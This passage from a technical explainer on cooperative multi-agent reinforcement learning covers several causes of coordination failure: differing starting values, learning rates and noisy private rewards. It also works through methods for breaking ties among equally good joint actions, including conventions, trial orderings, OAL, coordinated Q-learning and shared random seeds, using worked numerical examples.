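Let $G$ be the largest gap between the two tables in any entry. Every entry of one table lies within $G$ of the same entry in the other, so the two maxima also lie within $G$ of each other. Therefore

$$|D_{\text{new}}(s,\mathbf{a})| \le (1-\alpha)G + \alpha\gamma G = [\,1-\alpha(1-\gamma)\,]\,G$$

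No update can increase the largest gap. Once the team has updated every entry at least once, the largest gap is at most $1-\alpha(1-\gamma)$ times its size before those updates.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is 0.99, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 458 sweeps ($\ln 100 / {-\ln 0.99}$). In a task with ten states and nine joint actions, a sweep takes at least 90 steps, so the reduction takes more than 41,000 steps. In the obstacle game, each attempt ends at once, so there is no next-state term, the factor is 0.9, and 44 updates of every entry are enough.

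Amortila, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, derive the same factor for Q-learning that updates every entry at each step. They calculate how fast the distance shrinks between two imagined learners that receive identical samples. They use the second learner only to prove that a single learner's long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting values, but in a team both learners exist.

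The gap between agents' values shrinks more slowly when they update one entry at a time. Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, prove that the expected squared gap between two such learners still shrinks geometrically if the learning rate is small enough. They assume that a fixed rule chooses the actions and keeps visiting every entry. Their bound on the speed depends on how often the least-visited entry is updated. If the team plays some joint action only once in 1,000 steps, a sweep of all entries takes about 1,000 steps, and 458 sweeps take about 458,000.

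The slowest kind of difference to fade is a constant offset, where one table is higher than the other by the same amount everywhere. The two maxima then differ by that same amount, so each sweep multiplies the gap by exactly $1-\alpha(1-\gamma)$. If the agents update all entries equally often, the offset doesn't change which joint action ranks first. The robots that started at 20 and 30 also had a constant offset, but their policies diverged because they visited some joint actions more often than others, and the offset faded faster in those entries.

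Agents that see each other's actions can also explore with private random numbers. If one takes an action the other did not expect, both still see the joint action and update the same entry.

### When the difference does not fade

The argument that starting differences fade depends on agents updating the correct entry and continuing to visit every entry. If either condition fails, a small starting difference can last for ever. Suppose robot 1 starts with "both left" at 1, robot 2 starts with "both right" at 1, and every other entry in both tables is 0. The robots cannot see each other and always act greedily.

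Robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right, so they receive 0. Each assumes the other went the same way, so robot 1 lowers its entry for both going left and robot 2 lowers its entry for both going right. At a learning rate of 0.5, the two entries fall to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. They never reach 0, so each remains the highest in its table. The robots therefore split up on every attempt and never play the joint actions whose entries they update.

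Seeing each other's actions wouldn't help these robots. They would assign the reward of 0 to "agent 1 left, agent 2 right", whose entry is already 0. The entries that cause the disagreement would stay at 1, because the robots never play those joint actions.

Robots that can see each other get unstuck by exploring. Suppose each acts at random with probability 0.1, choosing among its three actions with equal chances. They then play "both left" or "both right" by accident on about 6% of attempts, so this first happens after 16 attempts on average. If they play "both left", robot 1's entry rises from 1 to 5.5 and robot 2's from 0 to 5. Both robots then rank "both left" first.

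If the robots can't see each other, exploration can leave a false entry in a robot's table. Suppose robot 2 once goes left at random while robot 1 goes left as usual, and they receive 10. Robot 2 assumes that robot 1 went right, so it credits the 10 to "agent 1 right, agent 2 left", which is really a head-on collision. That entry is now the highest in robot 2's table, so robot 2 keeps going left. The robots pass the obstacle in formation from then on, although robot 2 has recorded a crash as the best joint action. This does no harm in a game with one state. With several states, the false entry can affect the values of other states, and neither robot can work out from its own table what its partner does.

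### Different learning rates on the same data

Agents can also start with identical tables, see identical events and still come to prefer different joint actions. Let "both left" pay 10 and "both right" pay 6. Both robots start at 0 and see each other's actions. They play "both left" once and "both right" twice. The update rule gives these estimates:

| Learning rate | "Both left" after one reward of 10 | "Both right" after two rewards of 6 | Preferred |
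|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | both left |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.14 | both right |

The robot with the low rate has moved its estimates only a little from 0, so its preference depends more on the number of visits than on the size of the reward. For a learning rate $\alpha$, the estimates are $10\alpha$ and $12\alpha - 6\alpha^2$, and the preference changes at $\alpha = 1/3$. Two robots with rates on opposite sides of 1/3 therefore prefer different actions. If they then act greedily, they are stuck, because they no longer play either of the joint actions whose estimates need correcting.

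Robots with different learning rates can stop coordinating even when their starting values are high. Suppose both robots start at 20 in the original game, cannot see each other, and have learning rates of 0.5 and 0.1. They agree on a joint action for 13 attempts. On attempt 14, robot 1 selects "both left", but the highest value in robot 2's table is still 18, for "agent 1 left, agent 2 right", so they no longer agree.

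With exploration and visible actions, the robots in these examples would eventually agree, because each joint action always gives the same reward. This reasoning fails when rewards are random. Suppose the rewards for one entry have variance $\sigma^2$ and are independent across visits, and two agents receive the same reward on each visit. Agent 1 uses a constant learning rate $\alpha$ and agent 2 a constant learning rate $\beta$. The long-run spread of their estimates follows from the update rule in three steps.

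1. Each update multiplies the old error by $1-\alpha$ and adds $\alpha$ times new noise. In the long run the variance $v$ therefore satisfies $v = (1-\alpha)^2 v + \alpha^2\sigma^2$, which gives $v = \sigma^2\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ for agent 1. Agent 2 has $\sigma^2\beta/(2-\beta)$.
2. The two estimates move together because they use the same rewards. Their covariance $c$ satisfies $c = (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)c + \alpha\beta\sigma^2$, which gives $c = \sigma^2\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta-\alpha\beta)$.
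3. The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances minus twice the covariance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q_1 - Q_2) = \sigma^2\left[\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha} + \frac{\beta}{2-\beta} - \frac{2\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta-\alpha\beta}\right]$$

If $\alpha = \beta$, the expression is zero. For rates of 0.5 and 0.1, it is about $0.20\,\sigma^2$, so the typical difference between the two estimates is 45% of the noise in a single reward, and more data does not remove it.

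Suppose "both left" gives an average reward of 10 and "both right" gives 9, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 2, and the robots practise every joint action on a fixed schedule. At any moment late in training, the robot with learning rate 0.5 has a 27% chance of ranking these two joint actions in the wrong order, and the robot with rate 0.1 has a 6% chance. The robots disagree about 23% of the time. If robot 1 has the rate of 0.5, most of these disagreements would send it right and robot 2 left, which is the head-on collision.

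Two robots that both use a learning rate of 0.5 make mistakes more often than two that both use 0.1, but the robots in each pair always agree. A shared mistake lowers the reward by 1, from 10 to 9, while the collision carries a penalty of 20. Having equal learning rates can therefore matter more for a team than having good ones.

When tasks have several steps, the average estimates differ as well as the momentary ones. Amortila and colleagues prove that with a constant rate, Q-learning's estimates settle into a fixed probability distribution instead of a single value, and that its mean is at or above the true value. The mean can be too high because the update uses the maximum of the next state's estimated action values. Suppose two actions in the next state are each worth 10, and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four,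 so it averages 10.5.

Zhang and Xie show that the average error equals the learning rate times a fixed quantity, plus smaller terms, provided every state has a single best action. In their simulations of two small grid worlds with rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the final errors were roughly proportional to the rate, and higher rates converged faster. They also run two learners on the same data, one at rate $\alpha$ and one at $2\alpha$, and take twice the first estimate minus the second, which cancels the main part of the error. An agent in a team could do the same with two tables. If its teammates used the same two rates, all the agents' estimates would still match.

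### Decaying rates and the action gap

A learning rate that falls with the number of visits does not break lockstep in mQ-learning, because the agents have the same visit counts. Each agent stores its own counts, though, and these must stay equal too. Suppose two agents use the rate $1/k$ at the $k$-th visit, and both have an average of 10 after 99 visits. One of them restarts and recovers its table but not its counts. If the next reward is 4, the other agent's average moves to 9.94. The restarted agent treats the reward as its first, uses a rate of 1 and moves to 4.

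If agents use different learning-rate formulas, their value tables are no longer identical, but they can still reach the same joint policy. For example, one agent could use $1/k$ and another $(H+1)/(H+k)$. Both formulas meet the conditions for convergence, so if the agents keep trying every joint action, both tables approach the same true values. The tables then only need to be accurate enough to rank the same joint action first, and the action gap determines how accurate that is.

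Let $\mathbf{a}^*$ be the best joint action in state $s$ and let $\Delta$ be the action gap, the difference between its true value and that of the next best. Suppose every estimate that an agent holds for this state is off by less than $\Delta/2$. For any other joint action $\mathbf{a}$,

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}^*) > Q^*(s,\mathbf{a}^*) - \tfrac{\Delta}{2} \ge Q^*(s,\mathbf{a}) + \tfrac{\Delta}{2} > Q(s,\mathbf{a})$$

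The agent therefore ranks $\mathbf{a}^*$ first, as does every agent with errors this small, whatever its starting values, learning rate or private history. Each agent plays its own part of $\mathbf{a}^*$, so they coordinate even though their tables differ.

The amount of data needed depends strongly on the gap between the average rewards. In the example with averages of 10 and 9 and a standard deviation of 2, the errors must stay below 0.5. After 64 visits, a plain average has a standard error of 0.25, so 0.5 is two standard errors away. If the gap were 0.1, the same margin would take 6,400 visits. With a constant learning rate, no number of visits is enough if the gap is too small. At a rate of 0.1, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.46, so the gap must be at least about 1.8 for two standard deviations to fit within half of it.

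The argument has two practical limits. Agents don't know the gap in advance, so they can't tell when their estimates are accurate enough. And in the original obstacle game, where "both left" and "both right" both give a reward of 10, the gap is zero, so no level of accuracy is enough. Lockstep avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on accurate estimates.

### Constant rates when the other agents keep changing

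Any learning rate suits lockstep, as long as all agents share it. Without lockstep, a constant rate can be preferable, even though it leaves a permanent error. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) studies independent learners that see the state. For such a learner, the value of each action depends on what the other agents currently do, so it changes whenever another agent changes its policy.

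In an earlier version of the algorithm, all agents changed policy at times agreed in advance. Between those times, each agent faced a fixed environment, so it could safely use a decaying learning rate. Yongacoglu and colleagues drop this timetable and let each agent change policy on its own schedule.

1. It keeps one policy for a long phase, but with a small probability at each step it takes a random action instead.
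2. It updates its Q-values throughout the phase with its own constant learning rate.
3. At the end of the phase, it keeps its policy if the Q-values rate it within a set tolerance of the best.
4. Otherwise it keeps the policy anyway with a fixed probability, called inertia, and with the remaining probability it switches to a random policy from those within the tolerance.

If another agent switches policy in the middle of a phase, the data from before the switch are out of date, and a decaying learning rate gives them too much weight. Suppose an agent uses the rate $1/k$ for the $k$th update of an entry, and its partner switches after 5,000 updates. The old data still make up half the estimate after 5,000 more updates and fall to 1% only after 495,000. With a constant rate of 0.08, their direct weight falls below 1% after 56 updates. Full correction takes longer because the estimates for the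 next states are also out of date.

Inertia deals with a different problem, which is that both robots may switch sides at once. Suppose robot 1 is passing the obstacle on the left and robot 2 on the right. Each would do better by joining the other. If both switch at once, they collide, and then both have reason to switch back. With an inertia of 0.2, there is a 32% chance that exactly one of them switches, which puts them on the same side.

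The main theorem covers a class of games that includes every team with a common reward. The agents may have different learning rates, arbitrary starting values and phases of different lengths. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, if all the rates are small enough and all the phases long enough, the agents are at an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at any sufficiently late time. Lower rates need longer phases because the agents take longer to correct old estimates.

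The theorem also requires the tolerance in step 3 to be smaller than the action gap, which is the smallest non-zero difference between the true values of two actions in the same state, over all agents and all deterministic policies of the other agents. A designer who doesn't know the game cannot check this condition.

Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a game with two agents, two states and two actions each. They ran 500 trials, with phases that varied randomly in length between 5,000 and 15,000 steps. The agents started with random policies, and 26% of the trials were at an equilibrium at the start. That share rose to 62% after 10,000 steps, 97% after 30,000 and over 98% after 40,000. Both agents used a learning rate of 0.08, so the experiment tested different timing but not different rates.

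The agents may also reach an inferior equilibrium, such as "both right" when its reward is 6 and the reward for "both left" is 10.

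## How do agents agree when several joint actions are equally good?

Agents with equal tables can still choose mismatched actions when two joint actions tie for the highest value. The robots at the obstacle could earn 10 on every attempt, but they average only 2.5 if each flips its own coin to choose between "both left" and "both right".

When agents choose privately among tied joint actions, they are less likely to coordinate as their number grows. Wang and Sandholm use a game in which three players each pick a, b or c. The team gets 10 if all three pick the same letter, 5 if all three pick different letters, and −20 otherwise. Suppose every player knows these payoffs, privately picks one of the three best joint actions at random, and plays its own part in it. Of the 27 equally likely combinations, three give 10, six give 5 and eighteen give −20, so the average is about −11. In general,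 if each agent's action is different in each of $k$ tied joint actions, $n$ agents choosing privately at random all settle on the same one with probability $1/k^{n-1}$.

A tie is a problem only when the agents can combine parts of different best joint actions into a worse one. If every combination of left and right were worth 10, the robots could each choose at random and lose nothing.

Garrido-Merchán notes that in general no decentralised rule lets each agent pick its part of an optimal joint action without a shared tie-breaking convention or a shared random seed. This applies to agents that can use only the values. Agents that play together repeatedly also share a history, and several algorithms use it to create a convention that the agents were not given in advance.

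### Assuming that the best joint action is unique

*Value-function reinforcement learning in Markov games* (Littman, 2001) presents Team Q-learning, which has no way to break ties between equally good joint actions. Each agent observes the joint action, updates its own table of joint-action values, and plays its part of the joint action with the highest value. The algorithm assumes each state has only one optimal joint action, so all sufficiently accurate tables rank the same one first.

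Ties can occur during learning even when only one joint action is truly optimal. Agents that start with the same value in every table entry begin with all joint actions tied in every state. In Team Q-learning, these ties lower the team's reward but do not corrupt the tables, because the agents see which joint action the team played and update the correct entry.

Researchers disagree about how common ties are. Buşoniu and colleagues think there is rarely a single best joint action. *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that exact ties are rare in practice when the environment is random or a neural network estimates the values, and that an arbitrarily small perturbation can remove any that remain.

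Both views can be right, because one is about true values and the other is about estimates. Symmetry produces exact ties in true values, as with the two sides of the obstacle. Noise in the rewards then makes the estimates differ slightly, say 10.02 for "both left" and 9.97 for "both right". If the robots have equal tables, the noise breaks the tie the same way for both. If each robot has its own noise, robot 2 may have estimates of 9.96 and 10.01 instead. Robot 1 then goes left, robot 2 goes right, and the formation breaks.

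A deliberate perturbation has the same limitation. Adding 0.01 to "both left" in both tables works only because the designer chose the same entry for both robots. If each robot added its own small random number to every entry, the two would coordinate no better than if they tossed separate coins.

### Conventions and roles

A convention is a preference among joint actions that all agents know in advance. Wang and Sandholm credit Boutilier's 1996 work with the lexicographic version. The designer ranks the agents and each agent's actions, and these rankings together put all joint actions in a single order, much as alphabetical order sorts words. The robots' shared list in the earlier examples is an order of this kind.

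Buşoniu and colleagues apply the rule to the obstacle example, ranking agent 1 ahead of agent 2 and the actions in the order left, right, straight.

1. Agent 1 finds the best joint actions, "both left" and "both right". Its own part is left in one and right in the other. Left ranks higher, so it goes left.
2. Agent 2 knows the rankings, so it works out that agent 1 will go left. Among the best joint actions, only "both left" remains, so it goes left.
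3. If "agent 1 left, agent 2 straight" were also worth 10, agent 2 would still face a tie. It would use the ranking of its own actions and choose left over straight.

With more agents, each agent repeats the reasoning for everyone ranked above it and then for itself. The agents do not need to exchange messages or see one another's actions. The rule does need exact equality, so the robots must do the same arithmetic as well as hold the same list. If one robot's computer rounds 10 to 9.999999 and the other's does not, the first robot finds no tie and may choose differently.

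A designer can also assign roles, which remove some actions from an agent's choices. If robot 2's role rules out going right, "both left" is the only joint action worth 10 and the tie disappears. This works as long as the role does not remove an action the team needs.

If the agents can send messages, they need to agree only on who chooses first. Agent 1 breaks the tie any way it likes, for example by choosing "both right", and announces that it will go right. Agent 2 then picks the matching action. With $n$ agents, each step needs up to $n-1$ messages, one after another, before the last agent can act. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) gives a finite-time guarantee on the team's regret against the best equilibrium, even when agents have different goals and each sends only one randomised bit per round.

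### Finding an ordering by trial

Sometimes the agents have no shared ordering of joint actions, for example because different teams built them. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's Case 1, a shared ordering lets every agent run its own copy of R-max. In their other cases, the agents lack parts of that shared knowledge and recover what they need by acting.

| Case | What the agents have | How they make up for the rest |
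|---|---|---|
| 2 | An ordering of the agents and the number of actions each has | They number the actions and order the joint actions by number |
| 3 | They see one another's actions | They demonstrate their actions, then draw for first place |
| 4 | The number of actions each agent has | They try random orderings of the agents and keep the best |
| 5 | Only an upper bound on the number of actions | They repeat Case 4 for every possible combination of numbers |
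| 6 | As in Case 5, but with an unknown mixing time | They repeat Case 5 with larger and larger guesses |

In Case 2 an agent does not need to know what its teammates' action numbers stand for. Suppose robot 1 numbers its actions left, straight, right, while robot 2 numbers its own right, straight, left. In both robots' tables, the entry (1, 3) stands for robot 1's first action and robot 2's third, so when they play it, both go left and both record 10. Both robots end up with the same table, in which (1, 3) is the first of the two best entries, even though robot 1 does not know that robot 2's third action is left.

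In Case 3, each agent first plays its actions in turn until it returns to the first one, which reveals how many it has. Each then plays a random action, and the agent whose action has the lower number becomes agent 1. The agents make their random choices privately, but everyone sees the resulting actions, so they become common information. Two agents that each have three actions will draw the same number a third of the time, in which case they can draw again.

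Case 4 is harder because the agents cannot see one another and each draws an ordering in private. With two agents, the orderings match with probability 1/2. If they don't match, both agents act as agent 1 or both act as agent 2, so both play the action at the same position in the pair. With the numbering above, they can then play only (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), which give rewards of 0, −10 and −10. Their best reward is therefore 0, while agents with matching orderings reach 10, so the reward shows which attempts matched.

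The agents run $m$ trials. In each one, they draw new orderings and run R-max afresh for long enough to find a near-optimal policy. Each agent then returns to the private ordering and policy it used in the trial with the highest average reward. All agents receive the same rewards, so they choose the same trial and can coordinate without a convention.

If $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure for the whole procedure, the number of trials must satisfy

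$$\Big[1 - \tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\big)\Big]^m < \frac{\delta}{2}$$

The term inside the brackets is the probability that a trial fails, either because the orderings differ or because R-max fails by chance. For $\delta = 0.1$ it is 0.525, and five trials are enough. The team must then play the chosen policy long enough to make up for the poor trials. If the designer accepts a 1% loss of average reward, the paper's condition requires a final phase about 1,000 times as long as one trial. During this phase, the agents compare their average reward with the average from the chosen trial, and if it falls short, they all switch to the policy from the next best trial.

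With $n$ agents there are $n!$ possible orderings, which is 6 for three agents, 24 for four and about 3.6 million for ten. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that the number of trials grows polynomially in $n!$. They note that this is still polynomial in the size of the game when there are fewer agents than actions, because the joint table grows exponentially with the number of agents.

When all agents have equally many actions, they don't all need to draw the same ordering. Each agent uses its ordering only to find its own position in the joint action, so the team can play every joint action as long as no two agents claim the same position. Four agents claim different positions with probability $4!/4^4$, or about 9%, whereas all four draw the same complete ordering with probability 1 in 13,824. Ten agents would still need about 2,800 trials on average, each with a full run of R-max.

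In Case 5, if no agent has more than $b$ actions, two agents must test up to $b^2$ combinations of action numbers, so the trial phase becomes $b^2$ times as long. In Case 6, the agents do not know how long a policy needs to reach its long-run average, so they rerun everything for increasing values of this time and rely on later good play to make up for earlier losses. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that all the cases take polynomial time but leave open whether the more general ones are efficient in practice.

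### Play randomly, then repeat

Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a much simpler method for games with a single state. The agents play at random for a fixed number of rounds. Each agent then finds the first round with the highest reward and from then on repeats the action it took in that round.

Private random choices do not prevent agreement here. The agents have the same record of rewards, so they pick the same round, and the actions from that round are compatible because the agents played them together. No agent needs a joint table or a common starting value, or needs to know how many actions its teammates have.

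If two agents each pick at random from $k$ actions and only one pair is optimal, they choose that pair with probability $1/k^2$ in each round. The chance that they have found it after $k^3$ rounds is about $1-e^{-k}$. For the two robots, $k^3$ is 27, and because two of the nine pairs are optimal, the chance of missing both in 27 rounds is $(7/9)^{27}$, about 0.1%. Random play earns −2.2 per round on average, so over those 27 rounds the robots earn about 330 less than they would with perfect coordination from the start.

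The method works only if each joint action always gives the same reward. If rewards are noisy, a poor joint action may produce the highest reward by chance, and the agents will repeat that action forever.

### Letting past play decide

Wang and Sandholm's Optimal Adaptive Learning (OAL) requires neither exact rewards nor a tie-breaking convention. The agents see the state and one another's actions. Their rewards have the same average, but each agent may receive its own noisy measurement. Because of this noise, the agents may never see an exact tie, so a lexicographic order alone does not help them.

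Each agent repeats the following steps in every state.

1. It updates its estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities and computes Q-values from them.
2. It builds a *virtual game* that pays 1 for every joint action whose estimated value is within a tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ of the best, and 0 for all others.
3. It draws a random sample of $K$ joint actions from the last $m$ that the team played in this state.
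4. It checks whether its teammates' actions in the whole sample fit a single joint action worth 1, and whether at least one sampled joint action is itself worth 1. If both hold, it plays its own part of the most recent such joint action.
5. Otherwise it treats the sampled frequencies as a forecast of its teammates' play and picks at random among its own best replies in the virtual game.
6. Occasionally it explores at random instead, with a probability that falls towards zero but slowly enough that the team keeps trying everything.

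The virtual game keeps players from getting stuck on a suboptimal joint action. In the three-player game, choosing three different letters pays 5, and any player who changes alone lowers the payoff to −20, so learners that only look for a best reply can stay there indefinitely. In the virtual game, this joint action pays 0 and so does every change by one player. No player loses by changing, so the players keep changing actions until they reach a joint action that pays 1.

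Random sampling breaks cycles, as inertia did for the independent learners of Yongacoglu and colleagues. Robots that always reply to each other's last move can swap sides of the obstacle forever. Suppose instead that each robot replies to one attempt drawn at random from the last four, in which the two opposite-side patterns alternated. Half the time the robots draw different patterns, and their replies then put them on the same side.

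Step 4 biases the agents towards recent successes, which matters when the best joint actions overlap. Suppose "both left", "robot 1 left, robot 2 straight" and "robot 1 right, robot 2 straight" are all worth 1 in the virtual game, and the robots have just played the second of these. Given robot 2's action, robot 1 does equally well with left or right, and given robot 1's action, robot 2 does equally well with left or straight. If each picks at random among its best replies, a quarter of the time robot 1 goes right while robot 2 goes left, which is worth 0. Under step 4, each robot instead repeats its own action from the pair that was just worth 1.

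Wang and Sandholm prove that agents in any team Markov game converge to an optimal joint policy with probability 1. For $n$ agents, the memory length $m$ and sample size $K$ must satisfy $m \ge K(n+2)$, so two robots that sample one attempt need a memory of at least four.

### Why the tolerance must shrink slowly

The virtual game is useful only if it contains all the optimal joint actions and no others. Suppose every estimate in a state is off by less than $\varepsilon/2$, and let $\Delta$ be the true gap in value between the optimal joint actions and the next best one.

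- The estimate for an optimal joint action is above its true value minus $\varepsilon/2$, and the highest estimate in the table is below that true value plus $\varepsilon/2$. The two are therefore within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and every optimal joint action gets a 1.
- An inferior joint action falls short of the highest estimate by more than $\Delta - \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon \le \Delta/2$, that is at least $\varepsilon$, so the joint action gets a 0.

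The tolerance must therefore be more than twice the estimation error and at most half the gap. The agents do not know the gap, so they cannot be certain that any fixed tolerance is small enough. A tolerance that shrinks towards zero eventually falls below half the gap, whatever the gap is. But if it shrinks as fast as the error or faster, noise can keep removing optimal joint actions from the virtual game. One robot's virtual game might then contain only "both right" and the other's only "both left".

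The estimation error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log\log N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the least-visited entry. The tolerance must shrink more slowly than this, so $N^{-1/4}$ works but $N^{-1/2}$ does not, as the following figures show with all constants set to 1.

| Visits $N$ | Error bound | Tolerance $N^{-1/4}$ | Tolerance $N^{-1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
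| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.032 | 0.0010 |

If the tolerance shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, it is less than three times the error bound after 100 visits and about twenty times the bound after a million. If it shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, it is always smaller than the error bound.

A slowly shrinking tolerance makes learning slow when the best joint action is only slightly better than the next. If the difference is 0.1, the tolerance has to fall to 0.05, and if it shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, this takes 160,000 visits to the least-visited entry. Until then the team may settle on the slightly worse joint action. The theorem guarantees that the agents eventually coordinate but doesn't bound how long this takes.

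In 2008, Buşoniu and colleagues described OAL as the only known algorithm with a guarantee for every team game. They noted that it requires each agent to store a model of the game, a virtual game for each state, a model of its teammates and a value function.

### Coordinated Q-learning

In *Rational and Convergent Model-Free Adaptive Learning for Team Markov Games*, Melo and Ribeiro (2007) keep the virtual game and the biased sampling but replace the estimated model with ordinary Q-learning, and call the result coordinated Q-learning. Each agent runs the joint update with the rate $1/k$ at the $k$-th visit. Since the paper assumes a common reward and visible actions, all agents hold the same table. The difficulty was to find a tolerance that shrinks more slowly than Q-learning's error. For this they use a known result on how fast Q-learning converges, which gives the same error bound as above.

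They also explain why SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, would not work in its place. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, so they approach the optimal values however the agents behave, provided the agents keep trying everything. SARSA uses the next action the agents actually take, so its estimates become optimal only as behaviour becomes greedy. But the agents need accurate estimates in the virtual game before they can coordinate.

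Melo and Ribeiro tested the algorithm on the three-player game with runs of 1,000 rounds. Three learners came to earn 10 per round. When two of the players always chose a and b, the learner settled on c, the best possible reply, which pays 5. When one player always chose a, the two learners joined it and the team earned 10. Agents that follow a fixed convention cannot adapt like this, because they would keep playing their part of the listed joint action whatever a teammate did.

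The other experiments used small grids in which two players had to reach opposite corners without colliding. Each player had four moves, and each move failed with probability 0.1. The pair learned to coordinate in a 10,000-step run on a two-by-two grid. The run on a three-by-three grid lasted 200,000 steps. The number of joint positions rises from 16 to 81 between these grids, so the method scales poorly, like every learner that stores a joint table.

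### Exploring without losing agreement

In OAL and coordinated Q-learning, each agent can safely explore with its own random numbers because every agent sees the resulting joint action. When actions are hidden and an agent explores privately, its teammates record the wrong joint action. If each agent explores with probability 0.1, at least one agent explores on 19% of steps in a team of two and on 65% in a team of ten.

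Thompson sampling, a popular method for bandits, introduces private randomness without an explicit exploration step. It keeps a probability distribution for the value of each action, draws one value from each distribution and plays the action with the highest draw. Suppose both robots have the same distributions, with mean 10 for "both left", mean 9 for "both right" and a standard deviation of 1 for each. Each robot's draws favour "both right" about 24% of the time. If the robots draw separately, they choose different joint actions on about 36% of attempts, although their tables are equal and contain no tie. When their choices differ, they credit the reward to different entries, so their tables soon differ too.

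Nguyen, Parada and Chang (2026), in *Improved Multiplayer Bandit Algorithms for Bernoulli Rewards*, draw the general lesson for players who share a reward but cannot see one another's actions. Random tie-breaking, or Thompson sampling with unshared seeds, would prevent the players from reconstructing the joint action. Their own algorithm avoids randomness altogether. Like the bandit and Q-learning algorithms with bonuses described earlier, it gives each joint action an optimistic index that depends only on common data. They use the index

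$$\max\Big\{\tilde\mu \in [0,1] : D(\hat\mu_{\mathbf{a}}, \tilde\mu) \le \frac{\log(1 + t\log^2 t)}{n_{\mathbf{a}}}\Big\}$$

where $\hat\mu_{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average reward of joint action $\mathbf{a}$ after $n_{\mathbf{a}}$ plays and $t$ is the round. The function $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how hard it is to mistake one probability of success for another. The index is the highest success rate that the data do not yet rule out.

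Suppose a joint action has succeeded once in 100 plays by round 10,000. Its index is about 0.16, while the usual index, $\hat\mu + \sqrt{2\log T/n}$ with $T = 10{,}000$, is about 0.44. The tighter index lets the players abandon poor joint actions much sooner when successes are rare, as with clicks on a web page. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret grows at the lowest possible rate for such problems, including the constant factor. In the long run, players who give up private randomness therefore do as well as a central learner that may randomise.

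Alternatively, the agents can explore randomly using the same random numbers. A computer usually generates random numbers with a deterministic formula that starts from a number called the seed, so agents with the same seed produce the same sequence. At each step, all agents draw the same number to decide whether the team explores. If it does, they draw a whole joint action from the same sequence and each plays its part. Every agent therefore knows which joint action the team tried. The tables stay equal for the same reason as before, because the agents' random number generators also start in the same state and change by the same formula.

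Shared seeds also limit exploration, so ten agents with an exploration probability of 0.1 depart from the greedy joint action on at most 10% of steps. However, the agents' random sequences must stay aligned. If one agent draws an extra random number for its own use, all its later draws shift and it stops matching the others. The designer can prevent this by computing each number directly from the seed and the step count. One of Xu and colleagues' algorithms needs no shared seed because it stops exploring at a time fixed in advance. They say that exploring at random with a small probability would have required shared randomness.

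In a team game without opponents, some deterministic joint policy is always optimal, so shared randomness offers no higher final reward than a good convention. Shared randomness can help when there is an opponent. In an example from *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021), two team members earn $K$ only if both correctly guess whether an opponent will play left or right. If they always guess left, the opponent plays right and they earn nothing. If they each flip a separate coin, both are correct a quarter of the time, for an average of $K/4$. If they use one shared coin that the opponent cannot see, they average $K/2$.

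Agents that act in separate environments need different seeds rather than a shared one. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each agent works in its own copy of a task and pools its data with the others. One agent's action cannot reduce another's reward, so two agents that made identical choices would only duplicate each other's exploration. Each agent therefore draws its own seed, which leads it to a different plausible version of the task. The agent revises that version as the pooled data grow, but it keeps the same seed for a whole episode so that it acts consistently enough to carry out plans that take many steps.

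## What happens when each agent receives its own noisy reward?

Suppose the two robots at the obstacle each measure the reward with their own sensor, which is right on average but adds independent noise. Both robots start with 20 in every entry, use a learning rate of 0.5 and go left on the first attempt. Robot 1 measures 11 and robot 2 measures 8, so their entries for "both left" become 15.5 and 14. Their tables differ after one step, even though their starting values, learning rates and tie-breaking rules are the same. Line 5 of the lockstep proof applies only if every agent adds the same reward.

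If the agents use plain averages, their estimates move closer together as they collect more data. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two agents' averages after $n$ visits has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For $\sigma = 2$, that is 0.28 after 100 visits.

With a constant learning rate $\alpha$, the difference between the two agents' estimates never fades. Each estimate still has a long-run variance of $\sigma^2\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, but the two errors are now independent, so the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. At a rate of 0.1, the estimates typically differ by 32% of the standard deviation of the noise in a single reward.

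### A game in which the players never recover

Small differences between the agents' rewards can cause lasting losses. Chang and colleagues prove that mUCB's regret, which grows only logarithmically under a common reward, can grow in proportion to time when rewards are private, even though the players see each other's actions.

Their example has two players with two arms each, and each reward is drawn uniformly from within 0.05 of the average for its joint action. The following averages fit their argument.

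| | Player 2, arm 1 | Player 2, arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, arm 1** | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Player 1, arm 2** | 0.9 | 0.3 |

1. The players try each joint action once. Every joint action then has the same count and the same margin for uncertainty, so each player ranks them by its own four samples.
2. Suppose player 1 happens to rank (2, 1) first and player 2 happens to rank (1, 2) first. Player 1 plays its part of (2, 1), which is arm 2. Player 2 plays its part of (1, 2), which is also arm 2. The team plays (2, 2) and receives about 0.3.
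3. Both players see what they played and update the entry for (2, 2). The other three entries still have one sample each, and their margins grow by equal amounts, so their order stays the same in both tables.
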